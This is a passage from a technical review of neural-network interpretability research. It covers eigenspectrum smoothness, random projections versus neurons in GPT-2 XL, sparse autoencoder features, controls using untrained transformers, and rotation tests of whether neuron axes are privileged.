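With the factor included, the projections shrink as the layer gets wider, for both values of α. The sum of the eigenvalues still behaves differently depending on whether α is above or below −1. It roughly doubles from one width to the other when α is −0.7, and hardly changes when α is −1.5.

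A random projection mixes all of a layer's principal components in proportion to their variance. When α is −1.5, the first ten components account for about three quarters of the projection's variance, however wide the layer is. When α is −0.7, their share is small and shrinks as the layer gets wider, so the projection is a mixture of hundreds of weak components. A random projection is therefore a reasonable summary of a layer with a steep spectrum, although a researcher who has already computed the principal components could look at the first ten directly.

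### How smoothness depends on the stimulus

The idea that a smooth code needs a steep spectrum comes from *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), a study of awake mice by Stringer and colleagues. According to *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020), they recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex while the mice saw large sets of images, including 2,800 photographs from ImageNet. The variance of the nth component was roughly proportional to 1/n. This pattern persisted when the researchers removed the photographs' own spectrum from the images, so it was not simply a copy of that spectrum.

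Their explanation is that the cortex balances capacity against smoothness. A flatter spectrum would carry more information, but small details of the image would then dominate the response, and two nearly identical images could lead to very different activity. The critical exponent depends on d, the number of dimensions along which the stimulus varies. *Energy-information trade-off makes the cortical critical power law the optimal coding* (2024) gives it as 1 + 2/d. With α written as a negative number, a smooth code requires

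α < −(1 + 2/d).

The threshold is close to −1 for natural images, because d is very large. It is −2 for a stimulus with two dimensions and −3 for a dot on a circle, whose only dimension is its position along the circle.

A rough calculation shows where the 2/d comes from. Suppose the principal components are waves across the space of stimuli, with the lowest-frequency waves having the most variance. In d dimensions, the number of waves with frequency up to f grows as f^d, so the kth component has a frequency of about k^(1/d). A wave's squared speed is proportional to its variance times its squared frequency, or k^α · k^(2/d). The sum over all k is finite only if α + 2/d is below −1. The ½ζ(−α) formula leaves out the frequency, so it gives a threshold of −1 for any stimulus.

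Marshall and Kirchner appear to have measured α on photographs and the action on the moving dot. For photographs, −1 is about the right threshold, and a code that is smooth over all images would also be smooth for the dot. But the theorem shows only that smoothness requires a steep spectrum. A steep spectrum does not guarantee smoothness, because randomly reassigning the same activation vectors among the images could destroy smoothness without changing the spectrum.

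The theorem also concerns the limit of infinitely many neurons. A layer of an ordinary ReLU network has finitely many neurons and is a continuous function of its input, so its projections are continuous too. Marshall and Kirchner's jagged curves must come from rapid changes or from gaps between frames. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* adds that the practical advantage of a spectrum slightly steeper than 1/n is not obvious, even if continuity is desirable.

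Marshall and Kirchner also compare their networks with animals. They report that α is consistently below −1 in mice and macaques and about −0.7 in zebrafish, and suggest that larger networks may come to resemble the larger animals. The evidence from macaques is limited. Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, found an exponent close to −1, but they had recordings from only 166 neurons and warned that the estimate might not have converged. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* points out that such spectra are hard to estimate from noisy recordings, particularly when neurons outnumber trials.

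In people, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found a spectrum consistent with a power law over almost four orders of magnitude. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025) found that most individual areas of the visual cortex followed a power law, but some fitted it poorly. A single exponent may therefore describe some parts of the brain poorly, as it does the later layers of the autoencoder.

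### What the curves looked like

In the image model, the projections of early layers were highly irregular, while those of later layers recovered some of the dot's smooth motion. The average action was lower where α was lower, and the curves changed from irregular to smooth at about α = −1. The first layers seem to be an exception, since their α was already just below −1.

The relationship could be real even though the derivation does not explain it, but it might also have other causes. A neuron in an early layer of a ResNet responds to a small patch of the image, so the passing dot affects it for only a few frames. Neurons in later layers respond to larger patches and probably change more slowly, regardless of the eigenspectrum. The scale of the activations also matters, because doubling every activation in a layer would quadruple the layer's action without changing α.

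Dropout is a better test because it compares networks with the same architecture. Marshall and Kirchner varied the dropout rate from zero to 80%, and networks with lower exponents again tended to have a lower average action. Low action alone doesn't show that a projection carries information, since a projection that never changes has an action of zero. They also measured how much of the variance in the input the projections explained. The explained variance increased with the dropout rate and with depth, and the smoothest projections tended to explain the most. They conclude that random projections of these networks encode some global features of the input roughly linearly.

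One would expect this if a few strong components dominate a redundant layer and follow the position of the dot. Random projections are therefore useful for reading the main thing a layer represents. They are less likely to find one specific feature among thousands, especially in a layer with a shallow spectrum. GPT-2 XL had shallow spectra, with α above −1 at every depth. It is also unclear what smoothness would mean in that model, because text consists of separate tokens and has no obvious equivalent of moving a dot slightly.

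### Codes that nobody can decode

Redundancy makes a code easier to read but uses up capacity. At the other extreme is an optimal code, which wastes none. Suppose a layer must represent features that are each absent with probability S and take H bits to describe when present. Marshall and Kirchner calculate that the smallest number of neurons per feature is

R = 1 − S + (1/H)(−S log S − (1 − S) log(1 − S)),

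if each neuron also holds H bits. With 1,000 features, S = 0.9 and H = 32, about 115 neurons would be enough. This formula fits the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues well, except where those networks settled into arrangements that were more robust but less compact.

Marshall and Kirchner suspect that codes become harder to interpret as they approach this limit, and they describe a task for which an optimal code would be infeasible to decode. The network receives a prime number p, a number g and an exponent x, and must output gˣ mod p, the remainder when gˣ is divided by p. They choose g so that the possible remainders include every number from 1 to p − 1. If p = 11, g = 2 and x = 8, for example, gˣ is 256 and the network should output 3.

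Computing the remainder is easy even for very large numbers. Finding x from the remainder is the discrete logarithm problem. For p = 11, one can try all ten exponents, but for suitably chosen primes with hundreds of digits, cryptographers believe that no algorithm on an ordinary computer can find x in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits.

Suppose the last layer has an optimal code, meaning that it keeps only the bits the task requires. The layer then contains only the remainder. A fast method for recovering x from the layer's activations would also solve the discrete logarithm problem, so no such method exists if that problem is hard. Marshall and Kirchner add that a network trained to encrypt its input could make every bit of the input hard to recover.

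The argument assumes that discrete logarithms modulo a large prime are hard to compute, which nobody has proved. Kanno (2026), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?"), reviews new algorithms for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. They take less than exponential time, but nobody has shown that they are faster than older methods at the sizes used in practice. Yang (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文*, reports a Google result from the same month, but it applies to a different group of number systems, not to the remainders modulo a large prime used here. The argument could also use another one-way function instead of the discrete logarithm.

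Even if the assumption holds, the argument proves only that an undecodable code can exist. Marshall and Kirchner call the task "very likely learnable" for large numbers, though the proof doesn't need this. The evidence so far concerns small numbers, while cryptographic moduli have hundreds of digits. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained four-layer transformers on the task with moduli of at most 100. Accuracy on test examples was 13% when they sampled the training numbers uniformly, and their best models reached about 80% only after they changed the sampling.

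Decoding is also a narrower goal than explanation. "This layer contains gˣ mod p" is a short and complete description of what the layer represents, and a researcher can check it by running the network on known inputs, without recovering an unknown x. The researcher can also read the earlier layers, which must contain information about x for the network to compute gˣ mod p.

In practice, a learned decoder might fail long before this theoretical limit. In *Intractability of Learning the Discrete Logarithm with Gradient-Based Methods*, Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) studied whether a network can learn to tell if a discrete logarithm is odd or even. They proved that when p is large, the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, contains almost no information about the right answer. This remains true when repeated addition replaces repeated multiplication, even though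 that problem is easy. For example, to find how many times one must add 2 to get 3 modulo 11, one multiplies 3 by 6, the inverse of 2, and gets 7. A short algorithm does this for numbers of any size, yet in their experiments a network with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer succeeded less and less often as p grew. If a network trained to decode a layer fails, the information may therefore still be there and be easy to compute by other means.

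Language models differ greatly from the code in this argument. They are not trained on a task designed to hide its input, and no one has shown that their layers are close to optimal.

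## Explanation scores for neurons, random projections and learned directions

In their paper's final experiment, Marshall and Kirchner extend their method from image models to GPT-2 XL. They compare explanation scores for random projections with the scores Bills and colleagues published for single neurons, and the proposal to use the two together comes from this comparison.

### The GPT-2 XL experiment

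Marshall and Kirchner first measured the eigenspectrum at different depths of the model. The exponent α stayed above −1 throughout, so by their theory, random projections of GPT-2 XL should be jagged and hard to interpret. They thought this was consistent with the highly nonlinear nature of language.

They then tested whether some projections could be explained anyway. GPT-4 wrote explanations for random projections from different layers, and another model simulated the projections' activations to score the explanations.

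The average neuron score was high in the first layers, fell until about two thirds of the way through the model, and then rose again, but *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which summarises the same scores, mentions only a decline with depth. Random projections showed the opposite pattern, scoring well in the layers where neurons scored badly. Marshall and Kirchner hypothesised that the two approaches may complement each other, and that using both could bring researchers "close to the goal of understanding the outputs of large models".

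A plausible reason for such a pattern is that the layer spreads each feature over many neurons. No single neuron would then have a simple explanation, but a weighted sum of neurons might follow whatever they have in common. According to the paper's theory, this should happen where α is low. However, the paper plots α and the scores separately against depth and doesn't report how closely the two are related.

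### Problems with the comparison

The two sets of scores came from different simulators. GPT-4 simulated the neurons in OpenAI's original data. Marshall and Kirchner used text-davinci-003, an older and weaker model, for the projections because OpenAI's interface did not return the token probabilities needed to simulate them with GPT-4. A weaker simulator probably lowers the scores, so the gap between neurons and projections in any one layer doesn't mean much. The opposite depth profiles are harder to explain this way, because a simulator that was equally weak in every layer would lower all the scores without reversing the trend across layers. The change of simulator might still have reversed the trend if text-davinci-003 were worse at simulating some kinds of pattern than others, since early and late layers probably differ in the patterns they contain.

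The projections may also be an unrepresentative sample. Bills and colleagues scored every neuron, 6,400 in each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. The supplement to Marshall and Kirchner's paper describes two scripts for the language model. One draws random projections and keeps those with the lowest action. The other explains and scores the ten activation patterns per layer with the highest average maximum activation. It is unclear from the descriptions whether the scored patterns come from the low-action projections. Either way, the projection average covers only a few selected units per layer, while the neuron average covers every neuron.

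Ten scores per layer would also give an imprecise average. If the scores within a layer had a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.14 in each direction, which is nearly as large as the average score of all the neurons in the model (0.15).

Choosing projections for their low action could even inflate the scores. A projection's action on a text is the sum of its squared changes from one token to the next, so a low-action projection stays at much the same level throughout a passage. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a 2023 post about the small language model Pythia-70M, found that such directions can get misleadingly high scores. Some directions in the model's residual stream had high activations throughout passages made up largely of numbers. The explanation "numeric values, sequences, and lists" was enough to tell these passages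 from random ones, so it scored well on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts, even though it explained almost none of the variation within a passage.

Suppose a direction's activation alternates between 8 and 12 in five strongly activating texts, and between 0 and 2 in five random ones. If the simulator predicts 10 for every token in the strong texts and 0 for every token in the random ones, the correlation is 0.94, even though the prediction misses every change between tokens within a text. We can learn from a score like this what kind of passage activates the direction, which may be useful, but not what the layer does at each word.

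### What would establish complementarity

Marshall and Kirchner did not compute a score for neurons and projections together, so their complementarity remained a hypothesis. Opposite depth profiles do not establish it, because each score measures how well an explanation predicts the activations of its own unit. A projection's explanation may score 0.5 and still cover nothing that the neurons' explanations leave out.

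A projection also can't contain information that the neurons lack. Its activation v·h is a weighted sum of theirs, so anyone with all 6,400 neuron activations can calculate it exactly. But a projection might offer a shorter description. If hundreds of neurons each respond weakly to legal text, one sentence about their weighted sum could be more useful than hundreds of poor explanations.

One can check for this by simulating every neuron in the layer from its explanation, adding up the simulated activations using the projection's weights, and correlating the total with the real projection. By a rough calculation, if every neuron explanation scores 0.15 and the simulated activations are on the right scale, the total will also have a correlation of about 0.15 with a typical random projection. The errors do not average out, because a random direction adds up the explained and unexplained parts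 of the neurons' activations in the same way. A projection whose own explanation scores well above this level is easier to describe directly than through its neurons.

The next thing to establish is whether the two kinds of explanation together predict more than either does alone. This requires a common target, y, such as how strongly the model favours a particular next word. Let r₁ be the correlation between y and a prediction based on neuron explanations, r₂ the correlation between y and a prediction based on projection explanations, and r₁₂ the correlation between the two predictions. The best linear combination of them accounts for a share

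R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

of the variance in y. The table shows the result for r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.3.

| Correlation between the two predictions | Neurons alone | Neurons and projections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The projections raise the explained share by more than half if the predictions are uncorrelated, but add almost nothing if the correlation is 0.7, even though their explanations are equally good in both cases. The GPT-2 XL experiment provides no estimate of this correlation, r₁₂, so we cannot tell which row applies.

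A convincing test would score neurons and projections with the same simulator on the same new texts, and would choose the projections without regard to their action or activation. It would also compare equal numbers of explanations. Fifty neuron explanations plus fifty projection explanations could easily beat fifty neuron explanations just because there are more of them, so the combined set should be compared with a hundred neuron explanations.

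### Searching for directions that are easy to explain

A random direction has no particular reason to line up with a feature, so it makes sense to look for better ones. Bills and colleagues tried this in an experiment that one of them, Leo Gao, designed and ran. The search starts from a random direction v and alternates between two steps:

- GPT-4 explains the direction, and the simulator produces a list of simulated activations s from the explanation.
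- With s held fixed, an optimiser changes v to increase the correlation between v·h and s.

The new direction then gets a new explanation, and the process repeats. The second step is easy because, with s fixed, the correlation is a smooth function of v, so the optimiser can follow its gradient.

According to Atkinson and Feucht, the search reached an average score of 0.718 in layer 10 on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts, while the neurons in that layer averaged 0.147. The optimised directions scored higher than about 98.5% of the neurons that OpenAI had explained. This summary compares the directions only with neurons, not with the random directions from which the search began, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the optimisation.

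The second step works much like a regression that predicts the simulated activations from the neurons. A direction through a layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 adjustable weights, enough to match almost any list of a few thousand simulated activations, including a list for a concept that plays no part in the model's computation. A high score is therefore informative only on texts that the optimiser has not used. Even then, the direction may account for very little of the layer's activity. Because the search favours directions that are easy to explain, many random starting points could also lead to the same few directions, such as those for common punctuation marks.

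The result is still good evidence that the explainer is not the only cause of low neuron scores, because optimised directions in the same layer scored much higher with the same explainer.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a whole set of directions at once, and uses only the activations to do so. Explanations come in afterwards. The basic version, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied to the residual stream, has two steps:

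c = ReLU(Mx + b), and then x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + ….

Here x is an activation vector of the language model. Each row of the matrix M is a unit vector fᵢ, and these vectors form the SAE's dictionary of directions, usually called features. The number cᵢ is the activation of feature i, b is a list of learned constants, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The dictionary can have more directions than x has entries. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

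‖x − x̂‖² + β(c₁ + c₂ + …),

averaged over millions of activation vectors. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, and so pushes the SAE to rebuild each vector from a few features. A larger β makes the features sparser and the reconstruction worse. The directions must have length 1, since otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the directions long and the activations small.

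The earlier example of three features in two neurons shows what the penalty does. The activation vector (1, 1) could come from f₁ and f₂, each at strength 1, or from f₃ alone at strength 1.41. Both reconstruct the vector exactly, but the activations add up to 2 for f₁ and f₂ and only 1.41 for f₃, so the penalty is lower for f₃, the sparser solution.

The constants in b reduce interference. If only f₃ is present, at strength 1, the activation vector has a dot product of 0.71 with f₁, 0.71 with f₂ and 1 with f₃. Adding −0.75 to each and applying the ReLU leaves only the third nonzero. In the 2023 post on Pythia-70M, the learned constants were almost always negative.

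However, the surviving activation is only 0.25 when it should be 1. An SAE can correct this if it uses one matrix to compute the activations and another to rebuild x. In the example, multiplying the first matrix and the constants by four restores the 1 and still removes the interference. The SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* use two such matrices. Separate matrices also let an SAE detect a feature with one direction and rebuild x with another. Cunningham and colleagues used a single matrix because they expected the two directions to be similar, although the single matrix sometimes worked less well on MLP neurons.

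The dictionary is not guaranteed to contain the features the model uses. Training rewards accurate and sparse reconstructions, and there may be many ways to achieve them. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to single out one value. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break the activations down.

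### Learned and random directions in the same model

Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE features with random directions, the residual coordinates themselves, principal components, and directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for components that are as statistically independent as possible. They used the residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions and six layers, and scored 150 units of each kind.

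The team followed the procedure of Bills and colleagues, with GPT-4 as the explainer and GPT-3.5 as the simulator. They computed each score from five strongly activating passages and five random ones, 640 tokens in total. The explainer used a scale from 0 to 10, so the team replaced any negative activations of random directions and residual coordinates with zeros.

In the early layers, the SAE features scored much higher on average than any of the alternatives. Individual features varied a great deal. The first five in the dictionary for layer 1 were:

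| GPT-4's explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The SAE features' advantage shrank with depth. In layer 4 they scored about as well as ICA, and in the last layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, and that the score may also be less suitable there, because later features are more complex and are often best explained by their effect on the output. For example, one feature in the last layer promotes closing parentheses, and a description of the texts that activate such a feature could easily miss that effect.

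This comparison avoids several weaknesses of the GPT-2 XL experiment. The SAE features and the random directions came from the same layers, and the same simulator scored both. Cunningham and colleagues also computed scores on random passages alone to check for the problem with mixed scoring texts. All the scores fell sharply, but the SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in the early layers.

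They also checked whether the SAE features scored higher because they respond only above a threshold, while a plain direction responds to any positive dot product. They concluded that the threshold did not explain the improvement. The earlier post had reached a similar conclusion for an MLP block of Pythia-70M, where giving random directions a threshold of comparable size did not noticeably raise their scores.

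Random directions probably score badly because each one picks up a little of many independent features. By the central limit theorem, its activation is then roughly normally distributed, so most values are moderate and even the highest ones come from unrelated combinations of features. A direction that matches one sparse feature has many values near zero and a few very large ones, so the explainer has something definite to describe. Cunningham and colleagues found that units with more skewed distributions tended to have higher scores, but the correlation was only about 0.2.

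On this account, random projections should do better in layers where a few strong components dominate. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* offers some indirect support. Of the 2,048 principal components in an MLP block of Pythia-70M, the first 30 or so tended to be highly interpretable, while the rest were not noticeably better than neurons. In a layer with a steep spectrum, a random projection consists largely of such leading components and may share some of their interpretability. This is a weaker explanation for Marshall and Kirchner's scores, because GPT-2 XL has shallow spectra.

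The SAEs had clear limitations. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so the reconstruction lost a good deal of the information the model uses for prediction. SAEs trained on MLP neurons learned many features that were more explainable than neurons, but many others were dead, meaning they never activated. In one dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features were active often enough to score.

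Dictionaries with half as many features as the residual stream has dimensions also scored well, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The advantage of learned directions therefore did not depend on having more directions than dimensions, so the high scores are compatible with superposition but are not evidence for it.

### Features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

Pythia-70M is a very small model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports on SAEs that Anthropic trained on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model released in March 2024. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead.

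The residual stream contains the output of every earlier MLP block, so an SAE might rediscover individual neurons. To test this, the Anthropic team took a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary and correlated each one with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, which corresponds to at most 9% of the variance. The team inspected some of these closest matches and found that the neuron and the feature were almost unrelated in meaning.

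They then compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, explained each unit and predicted its activations on new text. The features scored significantly higher on average. In a second comparison, Claude 3 Opus used a rubric from 0 to 3 to rate how well the text that activated a unit matched the unit's explanation. The features again scored higher, this time against neurons in the preceding layer. The team also inspected 50 units of each kind by hand and found that the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

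This is strong evidence that the SAE features of a large model are easier to explain than its neurons. It is weaker evidence about directions in general, because the comparison included no random directions. SAE features and neurons also differ in how often they are active. With fewer than 300 of a million features active per token, a typical feature is inactive on more than 99.9% of tokens, so a few strongly activating texts can represent most of what activates it. The same number of texts covers less of the behaviour of a neuron that is active more often.

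A feature that correlates only weakly with each individual neuron could still be close to a weighted sum of, say, ten neurons, and a researcher could then describe it through those ten. The correlations were measured with one neuron at a time, so they don't show how common this is.

### Scores from untrained transformers

If explanation scores measure what a model has learned, they should be low for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this by training SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers compared five versions of each:

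- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights;
- a model randomised in the same way, except that it kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) and the matrix that produces the token scores at its output;
- the model as it was before training began;
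- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had no consistent vector.

The team scored 100 random features from each SAE with a test called fuzzing. Llama-3.1-70B wrote an explanation of each feature, then read passages with some tokens marked and judged whether those tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. Fuzzing takes much less compute than simulating activations, and the two methods' scores correlate.

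In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. The SAEs' reconstruction accuracy was also more similar between the trained and randomised models than between either and the control. The scores separated the models better at smaller sizes. In Pythia-70M, the features of the randomised models scored noticeably lower. Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study by Bricken and others found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers.

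A random network can contain explainable features because its input already has structure. Any particular word is absent from most texts, so words are sparse features. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list of sparse features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse features along new directions. An SAE can find those directions, and GPT-4 or Llama can correctly explain them as responses to certain words. In small experiments, passing the input through a random two-layer network seemed to make it sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the structure of the text or add to it.

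The features of trained and untrained models differed in a way that the average scores did not capture. The researchers measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the randomised models, features tended to respond to one token or a few, in both early and late layers. In the trained models, the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later features represented more abstract properties. A feature for the word "bridge" and a feature for famous landmarks could have equally high explanation scores, but a model would need to learn something about the world to have the landmark feature.

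An explanation score therefore measures how easy it is to describe when a unit is active. A unit can score highly even if it reflects only the words in the text and nothing learned in training. This affects the results above to different degrees.

The comparison between SAE features and random directions in Pythia-70M holds up fairly well, because both kinds of direction came from the same trained model and the model is small enough that the scores can still partly distinguish trained from random weights. The result shows that SAEs find directions that are easier to describe than random ones, though many of the SAE directions might do little more than detect single words. This concern is greater for the average scores in Claude 3 Sonnet, if the trend from small to large Pythia models continues. *Scaling Monosemanticity* has other evidence that at least some of Sonnet's features are abstract.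 One is active on errors in code, such as a division by zero or a misspelled variable name, but not on misspellings in ordinary English.

The score of 0.718 for optimised directions is the most open to doubt, because the search selects for high scores and an untrained layer may also contain directions that respond to single words. Marshall and Kirchner did not score random projections from an untrained copy of GPT-2 XL. If an untrained copy gave the same depth profile, the profile would reflect the architecture and the text rather than the code that GPT-2 XL had learned.

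Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers always run a randomised model for comparison and measure how abstract features are. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models. They tested only SAE features, so scores for neurons or random projections might still distinguish trained models from untrained ones.

A related control randomises the SAE instead of the transformer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) fixed either the features' directions or their activation patterns at random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They were nearly as good at helping classify texts (0.69 against 0.72) and slightly better at making targeted changes to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

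This result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that random directions scored far worse than SAE features, because the two studies test different things. Cunningham and colleagues computed a random direction's activation as its dot product with x. In an SAE whose directions are fixed at random, training can still determine when each feature is active, and a feature can have a good explanation because of when it is active, whatever its direction. The scoring methods and models also differ, so the scores are not directly comparable.

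Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data with known features. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions don't match the true features.

Scoring features by their effect on the output may separate learned directions from random ones better than scoring them by the texts that activate them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* tested whether a language model could explain how the output changed when a feature's activation was changed. The effects of a random SAE's features were not interpretable. The features of trained SAEs had more explainable effects, particularly in later layers. Cunningham and colleagues, who scored features by the texts that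 activate them, had found the smallest advantage for SAEs in those layers.

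## Whether neurons are better axes than random ones

An explanation score depends on the simulator and the scoring texts as well as on the unit. A rotation test compares neurons with random directions without using written explanations. Researchers multiply each activation vector h by a random orthogonal matrix Q and study the entries of Qh one at a time, as if they were neurons. Each entry is the projection of h onto a row of Q, which is a random direction. The rows are at right angles to each other, and there are as many of them as there are neurons.

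Rotating activation vectors by a matrix Q leaves the distance between any two of them unchanged. It also preserves everything a linear readout can recover. If the weighted sum w·h predicts some property of the input, then (Qw)·(Qh) predicts it equally well, because the two sums are equal. Rotation changes only the axes, so if the entries of Qh are as meaningful as the neuron activations in h, the neuron axes are not special.

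Even if every neuron represents a single feature, randomly rotated axes will be polysemantic because each one combines many neurons. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, each neuron has a typical weight of about 0.03 in each new axis.

### Rotating an image classifier

Early evidence suggested that neurons are no better as axes than random directions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues analysed units in the higher layers of deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and several methods failed to distinguish these units from random combinations of units. They concluded that meaning is in the space of activations as a whole rather than in the individual units.

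In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this by counting the concepts that units detect. They assembled images already labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them labelled pixel by pixel. For each unit, they compared the parts of the images where its activation was in its top 0.5% with the parts that showed each concept. The overlap score is the area in both divided by the area in either. A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04, and a layer's interpretability is the number of different concepts its units detect.

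They applied the test to a layer of 256 units in AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, trained to recognise places. A random rotation reduced the number of unique detectors in the layer by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. Rotation need not lower the network's accuracy, because the next layer can undo it by multiplying by the inverse of Q. A network can therefore be equally accurate whether or not its individual units are interpretable.

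The 80% may overstate the drop in the number of interpretable axes, because the count would also fall if many rotated axes detected the same few concepts. The automatic labels are also imperfect. Human raters found 194 of the 256 original units interpretable but accepted only 71% of the labels for them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) lists more than half of the 194 as object detectors. Neither the duplicate concepts nor the labeling errors seem large enough to explain an 80% drop.

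### Directions that beat neurons

Neurons can be better axes than random ones and still be worse than carefully chosen ones. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with the principal components of its activations. In the first fully connected layer, the first 42 principal components accounted for 80% of the variance, while it took 2,782 neurons to account for the same share.

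Principal components do best in this comparison by definition, since no other set of 42 perpendicular directions can capture more variance. Two other tests were less biased toward them. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons. The team also showed 22 people rows of images arranged from one end of an axis to the other, next to a shuffled copy, and asked which row changed coherently. On average, people did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer.

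The team recorded activations before the nonlinearity, where there is less reason to expect the neuron axes to be special. Principal components can also miss meaningful dimensions. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built 28 artificial edge detectors that differed in frequency, angle and phase. Principal component analysis recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, while independent component analysis recovered all three. They suggested that principal component analysis missed angle because its components must be at right angles to each other.

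In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) found directions by clustering the activation vectors of an early layer of ResNet-50. They scored each direction by the similarity of its five most activating images, as measured by another image network. The cluster directions scored higher than the layer's 256 neurons, its principal and independent components, and the features of a small sparse autoencoder. This measure may favour clustering, because clustering looks for groups of similar activation vectors.

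### Whether later layers can undo a rotation

Network Dissection rotates a layer's output, but the next layer can easily reverse that rotation. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) instead rotated the values just before the nonlinearity. They started with a small image classifier that was 92% accurate, rotated its first layer, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same with each later layer in turn.

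Retraining could not undo the rotations. Accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had random weights, and rotating later layers lowered it further. Rotating and freezing only one layer at a time still raised the error considerably, probably because a nonlinearity such as the ReLU then removes negative values along the new axes, and later layers cannot recover them.

This is good evidence that the axes matter for what the network computes. It does not show that each neuron has a clear meaning, or that only one set of axes would work. Brown and colleagues also trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and matched their neurons as closely as possible. The match was hardly better in wider networks, and trained pairs matched less well than untrained ones in all but the narrowest networks.

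In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025, published in full in 2026), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues reported more agreement. They found axes that were consistent between individual brains, between artificial networks with different designs, and between brains and networks that processed the same kind of sensory input. These results are compatible with those of Brown and colleagues because the comparisons differ. Two trained networks may match each other less well than two untrained ones but still better than they would after a rotation.

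### Residual coordinates in 12 language models

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues applied the rotation test to 12 language models from six families. The models had between 124 million and 3 billion parameters and included GPT-2 XL, the model in Marshall and Kirchner's experiment. The team tested coordinates of the residual stream after each block, which they call units or neurons, but did not test MLP neurons. Unlike MLP neurons, residual coordinates have no nonlinearity acting separately on each one, so in theory they should be no better than random axes.

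Their matching procedure comes from Khosla and colleagues. For each target, such as a coordinate in another model, it finds the single axis of the language model whose responses correlate best with the target's on one part of a set of texts, then measures the correlation on the remaining texts. The score is the average of these second correlations over all targets. The team calculated it for the native axes, random rotations of them, and the rotation that gives the highest score, which they found by gradient descent. They also tried partial rotations Qᵗ, where the fraction t runs from 0 for the native axes to 1 for a fully random rotation.

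A random rotation doesn't bring the score down to zero. The procedure picks the best of hundreds of axes for each target, and some axes will correlate with the target even if their directions are random.

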